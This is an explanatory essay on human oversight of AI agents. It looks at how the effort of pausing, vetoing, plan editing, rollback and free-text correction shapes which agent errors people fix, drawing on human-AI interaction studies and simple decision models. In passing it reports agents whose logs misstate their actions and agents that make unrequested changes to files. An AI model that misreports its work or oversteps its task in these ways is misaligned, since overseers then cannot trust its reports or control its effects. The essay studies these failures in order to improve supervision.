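# How the effort of correcting an AI agent shapes which of its errors get fixed

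## Five ways to correct an AI agent, and what each costs

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. People who give work to an agent can correct it during or after the task by pausing it, refusing one of its actions, changing its plan, rolling back what it did, or telling it in their own words what is wrong. These corrections take very different amounts of effort. Refusing an action can take a single key press, while clearing up a misunderstanding can take a paragraph of explanation and a long wait for the agent to redo the work. If people mostly fix the errors that take the least effort, easy controls might draw their attention to shallow errors and leave serious ones in place. This is plausible, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

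*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent has a goal and constraints. It receives a partial view of the software, such as a screenshot or a command's output, takes an action, and then receives a new view. Each action is a step. A plan is the list or graph of steps the agent intends to take, and a checkpoint is a saved state of the work that a person can return to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a checkpoint before every message from the user.

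Take an agent that prepares an expense report. A finance assistant asks it to collect the quarter's receipts from the company's subsidiaries, convert the amounts into euros, put them in a spreadsheet and email the result to head office. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, gave people a similar task to supervise, in which an agent turned scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailed it for reimbursement. Suppose the agent makes four errors:

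- It writes the dates in American order, month first.
- It converts British receipts with a formula that multiplies by 1.25, where the right rate is 1.15.
- Its plan covers three subsidiaries, and the company has four.
- It counts each expense in the quarter when the company paid it, although head office wants it in the quarter when the company incurred it. (Accountants call these the cash basis and the accrual basis.)

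### The five channels

The assistant may happen to be watching as the agent enters the dates and can then pause it. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the action in progress, and the agent waits for an instruction, according to Anthropic. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that works through web pages in a tab. The person clicks to take over the task and clicks again to give it back, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. A pause prevents further damage and gives the person time to think, but it gives the agent no information about what was wrong, so the person still has to correct the error some other way.

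A step veto doesn't require the user to watch the agent, because the agent stops and asks for approval. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's programming agent, a dialog shows the request. Pressing Escape once refuses it, and the agent continues without the tool it asked for. The user can also type a comment while refusing. Pressing Escape twice within half a second cancels the whole operation. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks for approval before most file edits, commands and network connections. This mode used to be the default, but Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in an automatic mode, where a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user.

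Claude Code's planning mode lets a person edit the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally doesn't change the source files until the person approves. The person can accept the plan, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. Research systems allow more detailed edits. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, which draws the plan as a graph, with boxes for subtasks and arrows for the results that pass between them. Users can add, delete, merge or split boxes by hand, or select a few and describe the change in words.

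Rollback undoes an agent's work after the agent has done it. When Copilot CLI is idle, pressing Escape twice quickly opens a list of earlier points in the session, one for each prompt. The user picks one and decides whether to restore the files along with the conversation. The program then deletes the later part of the conversation and puts the old prompt back in the input line for editing. The agent does nothing more until the user sends the prompt again. Rollback can undo only what the software recorded, so it can't recall an email that has been sent.

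The remaining way to correct an agent is with free text. A user can type a correction to Claude Code while it works, and the agent reads the message once its running tool calls finish and adjusts before the next step. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a similar mechanism for the GPT-6 models. A steering message does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started, and an acknowledgement means only that the message is in the queue. If the assistant types "wrong accounting basis" while the agent is sending the email, the correction arrives too late to stop it.

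### Where the effort goes

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents through five tasks each and saw much the same sequence every time. People checked the result, went back through the history to find what had gone wrong, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work. All 40 trials included a check, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to a correction. Effort cost therefore has parts, and a control can make one part cheap while leaving the rest as they were. Say a person last checked the work at step 4, sees trouble at step 12 and traces it to step 7. That person has inspected three steps one by one, and the agent now has to redo six, however quick the correction was to type. (The same authors turn these costs into a model of when an agent should ask for a check.)

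People can fail to notice an error before correction even begins. The most frequent agent error in those sessions was a mismatch between the agent's log and its behaviour. In one travel booking, the log recorded a click on July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9, so a person reading only the log would have no reason to object. People can also notice a problem but fail to diagnose it. In three trials with a cooking video game, participants saw an odd result but never found the first error because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

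The effort of expressing a correction depends on the size of the change. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, complain that agents in a text terminal make people type free-form corrections even for small local edits, and they offer editable drafts and plan cards instead. For sweeping changes, though, participants in the study by He and colleagues considered written feedback on the whole plan easier than editing the graph by hand, but riskier.

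Vague instructions take less typing but can make the agent less accurate. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair formatting in 280 Word editing tasks, with three wordings of each instruction. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, now an older model, got 62.9% of the tasks fully right when the instruction listed every change, 77.1% when it pointed to another object to match, and 40.7% when the agent had to work out the change from the document. Pointing to an example is probably the best trade-off between effort and accuracy in these tasks, although it didn't beat the full list for every agent tested.

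People sometimes fix an agent's work themselves to avoid the burden of a redo. In two of Zhou and colleagues' document trials, participants downloaded the file and corrected it because the errors were minor.

The sequence leaves out the risk that a correction breaks something that was right. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested small edits to office files. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made the requested change correctly in all 50 of the easy tasks, but in eight of them it also made a hidden worksheet visible, an unrequested change that may be harmless. Over a long series of instructions, such damage can accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) had models transform documents and then reverse the change, so that a perfect model would return the original. After 20 such instructions, the best models of spring 2026 had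 corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Those were heavy transformations, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again, and stronger models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to the damage from a small correction such as changing a date format.

Rollback has a different risk. It can remove good work along with the bad, and it isn't always clear beforehand how much will be lost. On one help page, GitHub says that restoring files keeps the user's own later edits, but in a warning box on the same page it says that restoring reverts them too.

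The table shows where each channel puts the cost. Its entries follow from how the controls work and are not timings.

| Channel | Noticing | Diagnosing | Expressing | Redoing | Risk of side damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | High: someone has to be watching | Can wait until the agent has stopped | One or two keys, with no content | The cancelled action, plus idle time | Low, though half-finished work may remain |
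| Step veto | Low for the prompt, sometimes high for the flaw inside it | One action, often without its context | One key, or a sentence with a reason | Little, since the action never ran | Low, though the agent may try another route |
| Plan edit | Reading the whole plan; gaps are hard to see | Needs a grasp of how steps depend on each other | Moderate by hand, more for large changes | None before the agent starts | Broken links between steps |
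| Rollback | Often late, after the damage | Finding the last good state | A few keys, then a better prompt | Everything after that state | Loss of good work |
| Free text | High, unless the agent asks | Enough to describe the problem | Long for a tiny fix, short for a sweeping one | From the faulty step onwards | Highest: the agent may misread or overreach |

A step veto takes less effort per use than the other corrections, but the need to consider one recurs often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent may act without asking. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Instead, a second AI model reviewed them and refused seven.

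At five seconds a prompt, 720 approvals take an hour. At thirty seconds, which seems nearer to the time needed to read a command and think through its effects, they take six hours. If a person had refused the same seven actions, they would have answered about a hundred prompts for each refusal. Users find ways to avoid the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

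### Shallow and deep errors

An error is deep if it is hidden, structural or both. A hidden error takes a special search to find, and a structural error lies in the goal, the plan or the way the parts fit together. A shallow error is both visible, meaning that it shows in what the person is already looking at, and local, meaning that a repair in one place is enough.

The expense report has one error of each combination. The date format is visible and local. The exchange rate is local but hidden, because the cell shows a plausible amount in euros and the 1.25 is inside the formula. Wu and Wu report a real case of this kind, in which an agent apparently replaced a formula for an average with a constant. The displayed values were correct, but the cell would no longer update when its source data changed. The missing subsidiary is structural, and it is visible to someone who reads the plan and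 knows the company. The accounting basis is hidden and structural, because every row looks normal but the rule for choosing the rows is wrong.

How visible an error is depends partly on the interface. If the agent never displays its plan, the user can't see that the plan omits a subsidiary. A wrong exchange rate is easier to notice when the spreadsheet puts it in its own labelled cell.

The assistant can request all four repairs in free text, provided they know what to write. Fixing the dates takes a short instruction, and fixing the exchange rate takes a cell reference and a number. The missing subsidiary and the accounting basis take a sentence each, after which the agent has to rebuild much of the report. Editing the plan works best for the missing subsidiary, since the assistant only has to add a step. The assistant can also put the accounting basis into the step that selects receipts,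 and the date format into the step that fills in the sheet, though few people would bother. The assistant can't correct the exchange rate this way unless the plan is detailed enough to include it.

A veto works against fewer kinds of error. It can block a badly formatted column or a faulty formula if the prompt displays them, but a refusal alone gives the agent no information about what to write instead. A veto is nearly useless against the missing subsidiary, because an omission produces no step to refuse until the agent asks to send the finished email. It is about as weak against the wrong accounting basis, because each step correctly applies the wrong rule. Permission prompts also appear when an action crosses a permission boundary, whether or not an error is likely there. Under Codex's default settings, for example, the agent can edit files inside the working folder without a prompt.

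Pausing or rolling back alone gives the agent no information about how to fix its error. If the assistant rolls back and sends the same prompt, the agent may well make the same mistake.

So the controls that take the fewest keystrokes also carry the least information, which is the main reason to suspect that they favour fixing shallow errors. A simpler explanation is that the wrong exchange rate may remain because nobody noticed it, in which case an easier or harder control would have changed nothing. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the effort of making a correction while keeping the errors equally easy to see.

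### Reading override rates

Many studies measure supervision by an override rate, the share of a system's prompts, proposals or warnings that people go against. The rate is easy to misread because overriding a system can mean either proceeding or stopping, so inattention can raise the rate or lower it. A doctor who dismisses all drug-interaction warnings without reading them and prescribes the drugs anyway has an override rate of 100%, while a programmer who approves all of an agent's requests to run commands without reading them has a rate of zero.

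Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right. It would be 97% if users supervised perfectly and refused exactly the 30 bad commands in every thousand, but also if 60 were bad and users refused 30 at random, letting about 58 bad ones through.

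To count the errors people miss, researchers must know which prompts were bad. Anthropic therefore planted a dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions, and the testers refused it in 143. The gap between commands and plans could arise because people read plans more closely or because more of the plans need changing.

### Three claims about cheap controls

The weakest claim is that easier controls change the mix of errors people fix. Suppose the finance assistant supervises many such reports and in a normal week fixes four shallow errors and four deep ones. After the company installs a one-key control, the assistant fixes twelve shallow errors and four deep ones. Deep errors fall from half of all fixes to a quarter, but the new control hasn't caused any deep error to go unfixed.

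Crowding out is a stronger claim. It would mean that the assistant now fixes twelve shallow errors and only two deep ones because attention that used to go to formulas and accounting rules goes to the prompts. Records from the new interface aren't enough to establish this, because they can't be used to count the deep errors the assistant would have caught without it. Testing the claim requires comparing work done with and without the interface, with about the same number of deep errors to find in each condition.

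The strongest claim is that the finished report comes out worse. Crowding out doesn't guarantee this. Eight extra repairs might be worth more than two lost ones, although that is hard to believe if the eight are date formats and the two are wrong totals. Even then, an auditor might catch the totals later. The report can also get worse without crowding out, if the extra corrections damage cells that were right. To test this claim, someone has to grade the report that head office receives.

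## Models of when a person will correct an error

All three claims assume that people weigh the effort of a correction against its benefit. Researchers proposed theories of this kind long before AI agents existed, first for conversations between people and later for software assistants. More recently, they have applied the same reasoning to people who take advice from AI. None of these theories is about correcting agents, so each needs some adapting.

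### Costs in conversation

Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) describes how two people make sure they have understood each other, a process called grounding. One person says something, and the other signals understanding by nodding, repeating it or giving a fitting reply. They stop when both believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, presumably because a number with one wrong digit is useless.

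In conversation, people try to reach mutual understanding with the least collaborative effort, meaning the least work for the two of them together. A speaker may therefore say a clumsy sentence and let the listener help repair it, if polishing it alone would take more work. People also prefer to repair their own mistakes, because a repair by the other person takes extra turns, and to do so at once, because mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes.

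Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort in communication, which they call costs, and the medium affects how much of each is needed. The speaker has to formulate and produce a message, the listener has to receive and understand it, and the other seven fall on both. These seven include the effort of handling delays, changes of speaker, mistakes and repairs. People reduce one kind of effort by accepting more of another. Someone writing a letter can spend a long time on a sentence because nobody is waiting for it, but a long pause on the telephone is awkward, so people there speak sooner and less carefully.

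Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a 1984 experiment in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. On the telephone, a tutor would first have the student find a part and then explain what to do with it. Tutors who had to type put both instructions into one message, because typing and changing speakers took more effort.

Typing a correction to an agent is a lot like typing one to a student, so the theory predicts fewer and larger corrections, but it does not necessarily predict that fewer errors get fixed. The finance assistant from the expense-report example might hold the complaint about date formats and send it with the one about the missing subsidiary. A one-key control would make small, separate corrections easy, and the finance assistant would probably make more of them. Counting corrections would then overstate the control's effect.

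The theory also fits agents less well because two people in a conversation share the work, so each has a reason to spare the other effort. An agent's effort matters to its user mainly because the user has to wait and pay for it. A fitting reply is also weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from an agent. It is usually good evidence in conversation, but an agent can produce a tidy spreadsheet that uses the wrong accounting basis. A person who applies the ordinary standard of conversation would take the spreadsheet as a fitting reply and accept it.

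### When a program should act without asking

Horvitz put burdens like these into a formula in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read incoming email, estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

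LookOut had to decide whether to act when it wasn't sure what the user wanted. Write A for acting and G for the user having the goal of scheduling something, with ¬ for "not". Each of the four combinations has a utility *u* between zero and one. Acting has the higher expected utility when the probability of G is above a threshold, which follows from setting the expected utilities of acting and not acting equal:

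$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The threshold for acting is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of acting when the user does. If the harm is 0.6 and the benefit is 0.4, the program should act only when it is at least 60% sure the user wants it to. If the user can dismiss an unwanted appointment with one word, and the harm falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to 20%. The program should then act even in some cases where the user probably doesn't want the appointment.

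Horvitz recommends making automated services easy to stop and limiting the harm from bad guesses. But an easy control can increase the number of errors an agent makes, because its designers can let it act on weaker evidence. If people fix more shallow errors after a company installs a one-key control, part of the reason may be that the agent is making more of them.

LookOut could also ask the user whether to act. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is middling. The single threshold then becomes two, and the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. A user deciding whether to correct the program faces a similar comparison, but first has to notice that something is wrong.

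### Effort and overreliance

Noticing an error takes effort too, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose between engaging with the task, by solving it or checking the AI's answer, and simply accepting the answer. An explanation from the AI should therefore reduce overreliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong) only if it makes checking much easier. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, which some researchers blamed on biases in human thinking rather than on this kind of choice.

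The study included five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Some groups were used in more than one comparison. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

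The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares). As the researchers had predicted, it made no observable difference in small mazes, because those are easy to solve anyway. They had also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. When they replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which is much harder to check, overreliance went up again.

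In a small exploratory experiment, the display turned the maze path blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In a final experiment, people put a higher price on the explanations when the explanations were easy to read or the maze was hard.

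This is good evidence that effort affects whether people notice errors. It has little to do with the effort of correcting them, because participants in every condition could reject the AI's answer by choosing another exit, without redoing anything. The effect of the bonus may also be hard to reproduce at work. Participants knew what each maze was worth before they looked at it, but the finance assistant doesn't know that the report contains a costly accounting error, and so has no special reason to look for one.

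*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same account to programmers who review code from agents. A reviewer who skims the changes is trading off the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake. However, nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that carry out long tasks.

### A rule for a single correction

A simple rule can connect these theories to the five correction channels. It is an illustration and has not been fitted to any data. Once a person has noticed an error, they correct it through a given channel if

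$$\text{chance the repair works}\times\text{loss avoided} > \text{expression cost}+\text{redo cost}+\text{expected side damage}$$

Suppose the assistant notices the wrong accounting basis, which would take 120 minutes to sort out later. A written correction has a three-in-four chance of working, so it saves an expected 90 minutes. It takes 2 minutes to write, the agent needs 25 minutes to rebuild the report, and the assistant expects to lose about 5 minutes to damage in other parts. The total is 32 minutes, so the correction is well worth making. When the expected saving exceeds the total time, as it does here, the chance that the error gets fixed is the chance that the assistant notices it times the chance that the repair works.

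Suppose a task has one shallow error and one deep error, and a new control cuts the time needed for any correction from 6 minutes to 1. The shallow error wastes 5 minutes if it isn't corrected, and the person notices it 90% of the time. The deep error wastes 120 minutes if it isn't corrected, and the person notices it 10% of the time. Corrections always work and cause no other damage.

| | Correction costs 6 minutes | Correction costs 1 minute | Costs 1 minute, and noticing of deep errors halves |
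|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow errors fixed | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Deep errors fixed | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Deep errors as a share of all fixes | 100% | 10% | About 5% |
| Expected loss avoided | 12 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Expected effort of correcting | 0.6 minutes | 1 minute | 0.95 minutes |
| Net gain | 11.4 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 9.55 minutes |

When a correction takes 6 minutes, nobody would fix a shallow error that wastes only 5, so all the fixes are of deep errors. When it takes 1 minute, the person fixes every shallow error they notice, and deep errors fall to a tenth of all fixes. The person still fixes as many deep errors as before and saves 4.1 minutes compared with the 6-minute case.

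Under the rule's assumptions, an easier control can't make things worse as long as people notice the same errors. Every extra correction avoids a loss greater than the effort it takes, and the corrections people already made become easier. The result can change if the small corrections take up attention. If the person now notices the deep error only 5% of the time, the net gain falls below what it was with the harder control. The break-even point is about 6.6%, so the rate of noticing would have to drop by roughly a third before the easier control did harm. That threshold depends on how much time the deep error wastes. If it wasted 30 minutes instead of 120, the easier control would still be an improvement even if the person noticed the error half as often.

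The harmless and harmful cases would look almost the same in a record of corrections, because deep errors make up 10% of the fixes in one and about 5% in the other.

Some of the example's assumptions favor low-effort controls. Repairs sometimes fail or break something else, and a person who underestimates this risk will make corrections that aren't worth the effort. The example also leaves out the bundling of corrections that Clark and Brennan's theory predicts. Someone already spending 6 minutes to fix the deep error could mention the shallow one in the same message with almost no extra effort. But they notice the deep error so rarely that bundling would avoid less than half a minute of additional loss.

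The "loss avoided" has to be a loss to the person making the correction, and this could matter more. If the wrong totals waste 120 minutes of the company's time but the assistant loses only 4 minutes to apologising, the assistant won't spend 6 minutes correcting them. In that case, a control that took less time to use would increase the number of deep errors fixed.

### Noticing as a choice

The worked example treats noticing as fixed until the cheap control disturbs it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let people choose how hard to look. In their model, a worker can do a task alone or delegate it to an AI, and after delegating can spend effort *s* on checking. The worker redoes the task on finding an error. The part of the worker's payoff that depends on checking is

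$$\Phi(s)=(1-p_a)\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w-C\big]\phi(s)-C_v(s)$$

Here 1 − *p_a* is the chance that the AI got the task wrong, and *φ(s)* is the chance that checking reveals the error. The worker gains *b* from success, loses *ℓ* from failure, and succeeds at the repair with probability *p_w*. *C* is the effort of the repair, and *C_v(s)* is the effort of checking. The first checks catch the obvious errors, and deeper checks, such as recomputing a result or asking an expert, take increasing effort.

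When the repair effort *C* is lower, finding an error is worth more, so the worker should look harder. With the paper's example values and a worker whose checking ability is 1 on the paper's scale, cutting *C* from 4 units to 1 raises the estimated chance of detecting an error from 53% to 61%. This works against crowding out, because a control that is easier to use would lead people to notice more errors.

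This may not help with deep errors. The model has one repair cost for all errors, but a real control might only make date formats easier to fix. That would give the assistant a reason to look for more date format errors, but no new reason to examine the accounting. The model also can't produce the crowding out shown in the worked example. Huang and colleagues consider a version with a limited budget of time and attention, but only doing the task and checking it draw on that budget, so a worker who makes twenty small corrections has just as much time left for checking as before. Whether that is true of real people is a fairly central empirical question.

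Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of doctors reading chest X-rays with an AI's help. They calculate that one doctor spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. This suggests that a check might catch few errors, but the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 38 cases, and the doctor with the AI got only one more of them fully right than the AI did alone. They present the result as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the model.

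### When an agent should ask for a check

When a person corrects an error depends largely on when they check the agent's work. An agent could ask for a check after every step, which is tedious, or only at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled every later step. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the best times to check between these extremes. It follows the sequence of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing that they saw in sessions with eight people. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to check even if they could take control at any time.

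Suppose the person last confirmed the work at step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. If each kind of action always takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task from step *i* is

$$T[i,j]=t_{\text{confirm}}+P\,V_j+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}Q_m\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{correct}}+(j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}+V_{m-1}\big]$$

*P* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and *Q_m* is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. *V* is the expected time remaining from a given step if the agent chooses its later checks optimally. If the person finds nothing wrong at a check, they spend only the time to confirm. If they find an error, they inspect each step since the last check until they reach the faulty one, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there.

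In the earlier example of an error found late, the person had to inspect three steps and the agent had to redo six. In one of the paper's simulations, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. At those rates, the episode would take 10 + 9 + 60 = 79 seconds, plus the time to write the correction. A computer can find the best schedule by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

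The model's schedule of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step task, the schedule includes a check at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, but only a check at the end if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that an output is clearly right or wrong, that the person doesn't know the task well and so reviews the steps in order, that errors spread to later steps, and that everything before a confirmed step is correct. The calculation leaves out the time to write a correction because the person has to fix every error eventually, so this time doesn't affect where the checks should go. That is valid for a scheduling problem, but it means the model assumes people will make a correction whether it takes one key press or a page of explanation, so it can't show how effort affects which errors get fixed.

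Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end, plus one trial without an error. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

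Almost all of the benefit came from early errors, where the extra checks cut task time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower for late errors. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to think about.

The experiment supports the idea that well-timed checks reduce rework, but it is much weaker evidence about which errors people fix. Participants corrected the agent by clicking "Mark as Wrong" on the faulty step, after which the agent redid the rest, so they never had to put a correction into words. Six of the seven trials contained an error, which would make participants watchful. The experiment also compared well-timed checks only with a single check at the end. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency, so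 the number of checks probably matters more than their exact positions.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar conclusion about early checks with a different model. Their model minimises the remaining error plus the effort of checking, without requiring the final result to be correct. It assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later checks take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the best schedule starts with closely spaced checks, and the gaps between them never shrink. If a long gap came before a short one, swapping them would leave the total error unchanged and move one check earlier, when it takes less effort.

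Each check in this model removes only part of the error, which is more realistic than assuming that people catch everything, but the fraction removed is the same whether the problem is a date format or an accounting rule.

### What happens when a check misses something

People sometimes miss an agent's errors. The original eight participants never found the first error in three cooking-game trials and failed to identify an error in two hotel bookings. In the bookings, it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, for example when the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

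A missed error does more damage than the model accounts for. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 3 and the person approves the work at step 4. When trouble appears at step 12, the person starts looking at step 5, because they have already approved everything earlier. They may inspect eight steps without finding the cause, or fix only a symptom.

Extra checks help only if they can catch errors that earlier checks missed. If a person has a 50% chance of catching an error at each of three checks, and the chances are independent, the error survives all three 12.5% of the time. But people tend to miss a hidden error for the same reason each time. If the assistant misses the wrong accounting basis because every row looks normal, the rows will look just as normal at the next check. In the extreme case, where all three checks always have the same result, the error survives 50% of the time,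 just as it would with one check.

Engineers of large computers have a similar problem with silent errors, which corrupt data without stopping the program. A saved checkpoint may then contain the corruption. Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, explain that checkpoints must be combined with a verification that guarantees they contain no corrupted data. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) places a verification immediately before the last checkpoint in each cycle, so there is always a correct state to return to. When verifications can miss errors, even the latest checkpoint may be corrupted. A scheme by Benoit, Herault and colleagues therefore keeps older checkpoints and returns to the oldest if a verification detects an error.

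The same reasoning applies to a person using rollback. If their checks are unreliable, they should sometimes go back further than the last state they approved, which destroys more good work. Missing errors therefore makes corrections more destructive as well as rarer. The engineers have an advantage, though, because they can run a test that catches every error they care about, or rely on errors to show up within a limited time. By contrast, an accounting error may not show up until an audit the following year.

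### Which cost is the bottleneck?

In the worked example, people leave shallow errors unfixed because correcting them takes effort, and deep errors because they usually don't notice them. Once a correction takes 1 minute, cutting that to zero would save only another minute per task. Raising the share of deep errors that people notice from 10% to 20% would avoid another 12 minutes of loss.

Recent studies of agents suggest that people often leave errors uncorrected because they don't notice them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading a log of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising a programming agent were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.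 These results don't rule out that people also leave many errors they notice uncorrected because fixing them is a nuisance.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to measure noticing and repair separately. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) did this for AI agents that check their own work. On average, the agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they fixed roughly 30% overall. Researchers could not tell from the 30% alone whether detection or repair was the greater problem. An experiment with people could plant known errors, let participants work as usual, and ask them afterwards which errors they had noticed.

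If participants leave errors uncorrected mainly because expressing a correction takes effort, they will be able to name errors that they noticed but didn't fix. A control that is easier to use will then increase the share of noticed errors that they fix, especially minor ones, without changing how many they notice. If participants leave errors uncorrected mainly because they don't notice them, they will already be fixing nearly every error they see. An easier control will then make little difference, but a display that makes errors more obvious will make a large one.

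Unlike either explanation alone, crowding out predicts that people will notice fewer of the planted deep errors after they get the easier control, even though those errors are no harder to see than before.

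## Experiments on the cost of commenting and undoing

Long before AI agents existed, researchers varied how much effort a correction took and observed what people did as they commented on drafts, fixed misheard words in dictation, or solved puzzles with a slow undo command. Errors were fairly easy to notice in most of these tasks because all of the work was on the page or screen. The experiments are therefore mainly about what people do after they notice an error, which the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues left open.

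### Spoken and written comments

A comment on a draft is a lot like a free-text correction to an agent, because the reviewer describes a problem and someone else repairs it. Explaining that an argument comes in the wrong order takes more words than pointing out a misspelling, so a slow medium should discourage comments on structure more than comments on spelling.

*Expressive richness* (Chalfonte, Fish and Kraut, 1991) compared speech with text as media for revising documents. Spoken comments were better suited to structural and semantic problems, according to a summary in *RichReview* (Yoon, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which gives no figures for the size of the difference. Yoon and colleagues add that speaking is faster than writing or typing, which makes speech efficient for conveying complex ideas, and that pen marks are popular for light copyediting.

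This partly supports the claim that controls change the mix of errors people report, but the mix can shift toward either shallow or deep errors. A one-key veto saves effort on objections that need no explanation, while a microphone saves effort on those that need a paragraph, which are more often about deep errors. Letting the finance assistant talk to the agent would help more with correcting the accounting basis than the date format.

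The person who receives a spoken comment also has to be able to use it. In *Distributed collaborative writing*, Neuwirth, Chandhok and Charney (1994) paired writers with reviewers who either spoke or wrote their comments, and the writers used the comments to revise their drafts. The writers found the spoken comments usable, although speech and writing each had advantages for particular types of comment. Yoon and colleagues describe spoken comments as more detailed and nuanced than written ones, which can make the recipient more receptive to them.

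An agent doesn't need criticism softened, so part of that advantage probably disappears, but so does the main drawback of speech. People rarely use voice comments on documents, likely in part because listening to a recording is slower than reading a note. In Clark and Brennan's terms, speech shifts effort from the reviewer to the writer. An agent can work from a transcript in moments, so speech may well be more useful for correcting agents than for correcting colleagues, provided the transcript is accurate.

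The design of the commenting tool can also matter. Wojahn, Neuwirth and Bullock (1998), in *Effects of Interfaces for Annotation on Communication in a Collaborative Task*, studied how annotation interfaces affect communication between co-authors. According to a summary in a later paper, *The Annotators’ Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations*, people often kept comments brief and elaborated less when comments were hard to produce.

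That doesn't quite fit Clark and Brennan's theory, which predicts fewer, larger messages. These reviewers seem to have dropped some of the content instead of saving it for a larger message. The effort of correcting an agent could therefore do damage even when the person reports a deep error. Any log would count "Check the accounting" as a correction, but the agent would have to guess what was wrong with the accounting. The Word-editing tests by Ding and colleagues showed how much less accurate an agent can be when it has to work out the change for itself.

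Reviewers may also favour shallow errors for reasons unrelated to the controls. *The Annotators’ Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* describes an observational study in which five professional writing tutors each reviewed a four-page essay. Two used a pen and three used Microsoft Word. All five went through the essay at least twice. They first marked grammar and similar problems, then read or skimmed the essay again for issues such as the structure of the argument, which they wrote about at the end or in an email.

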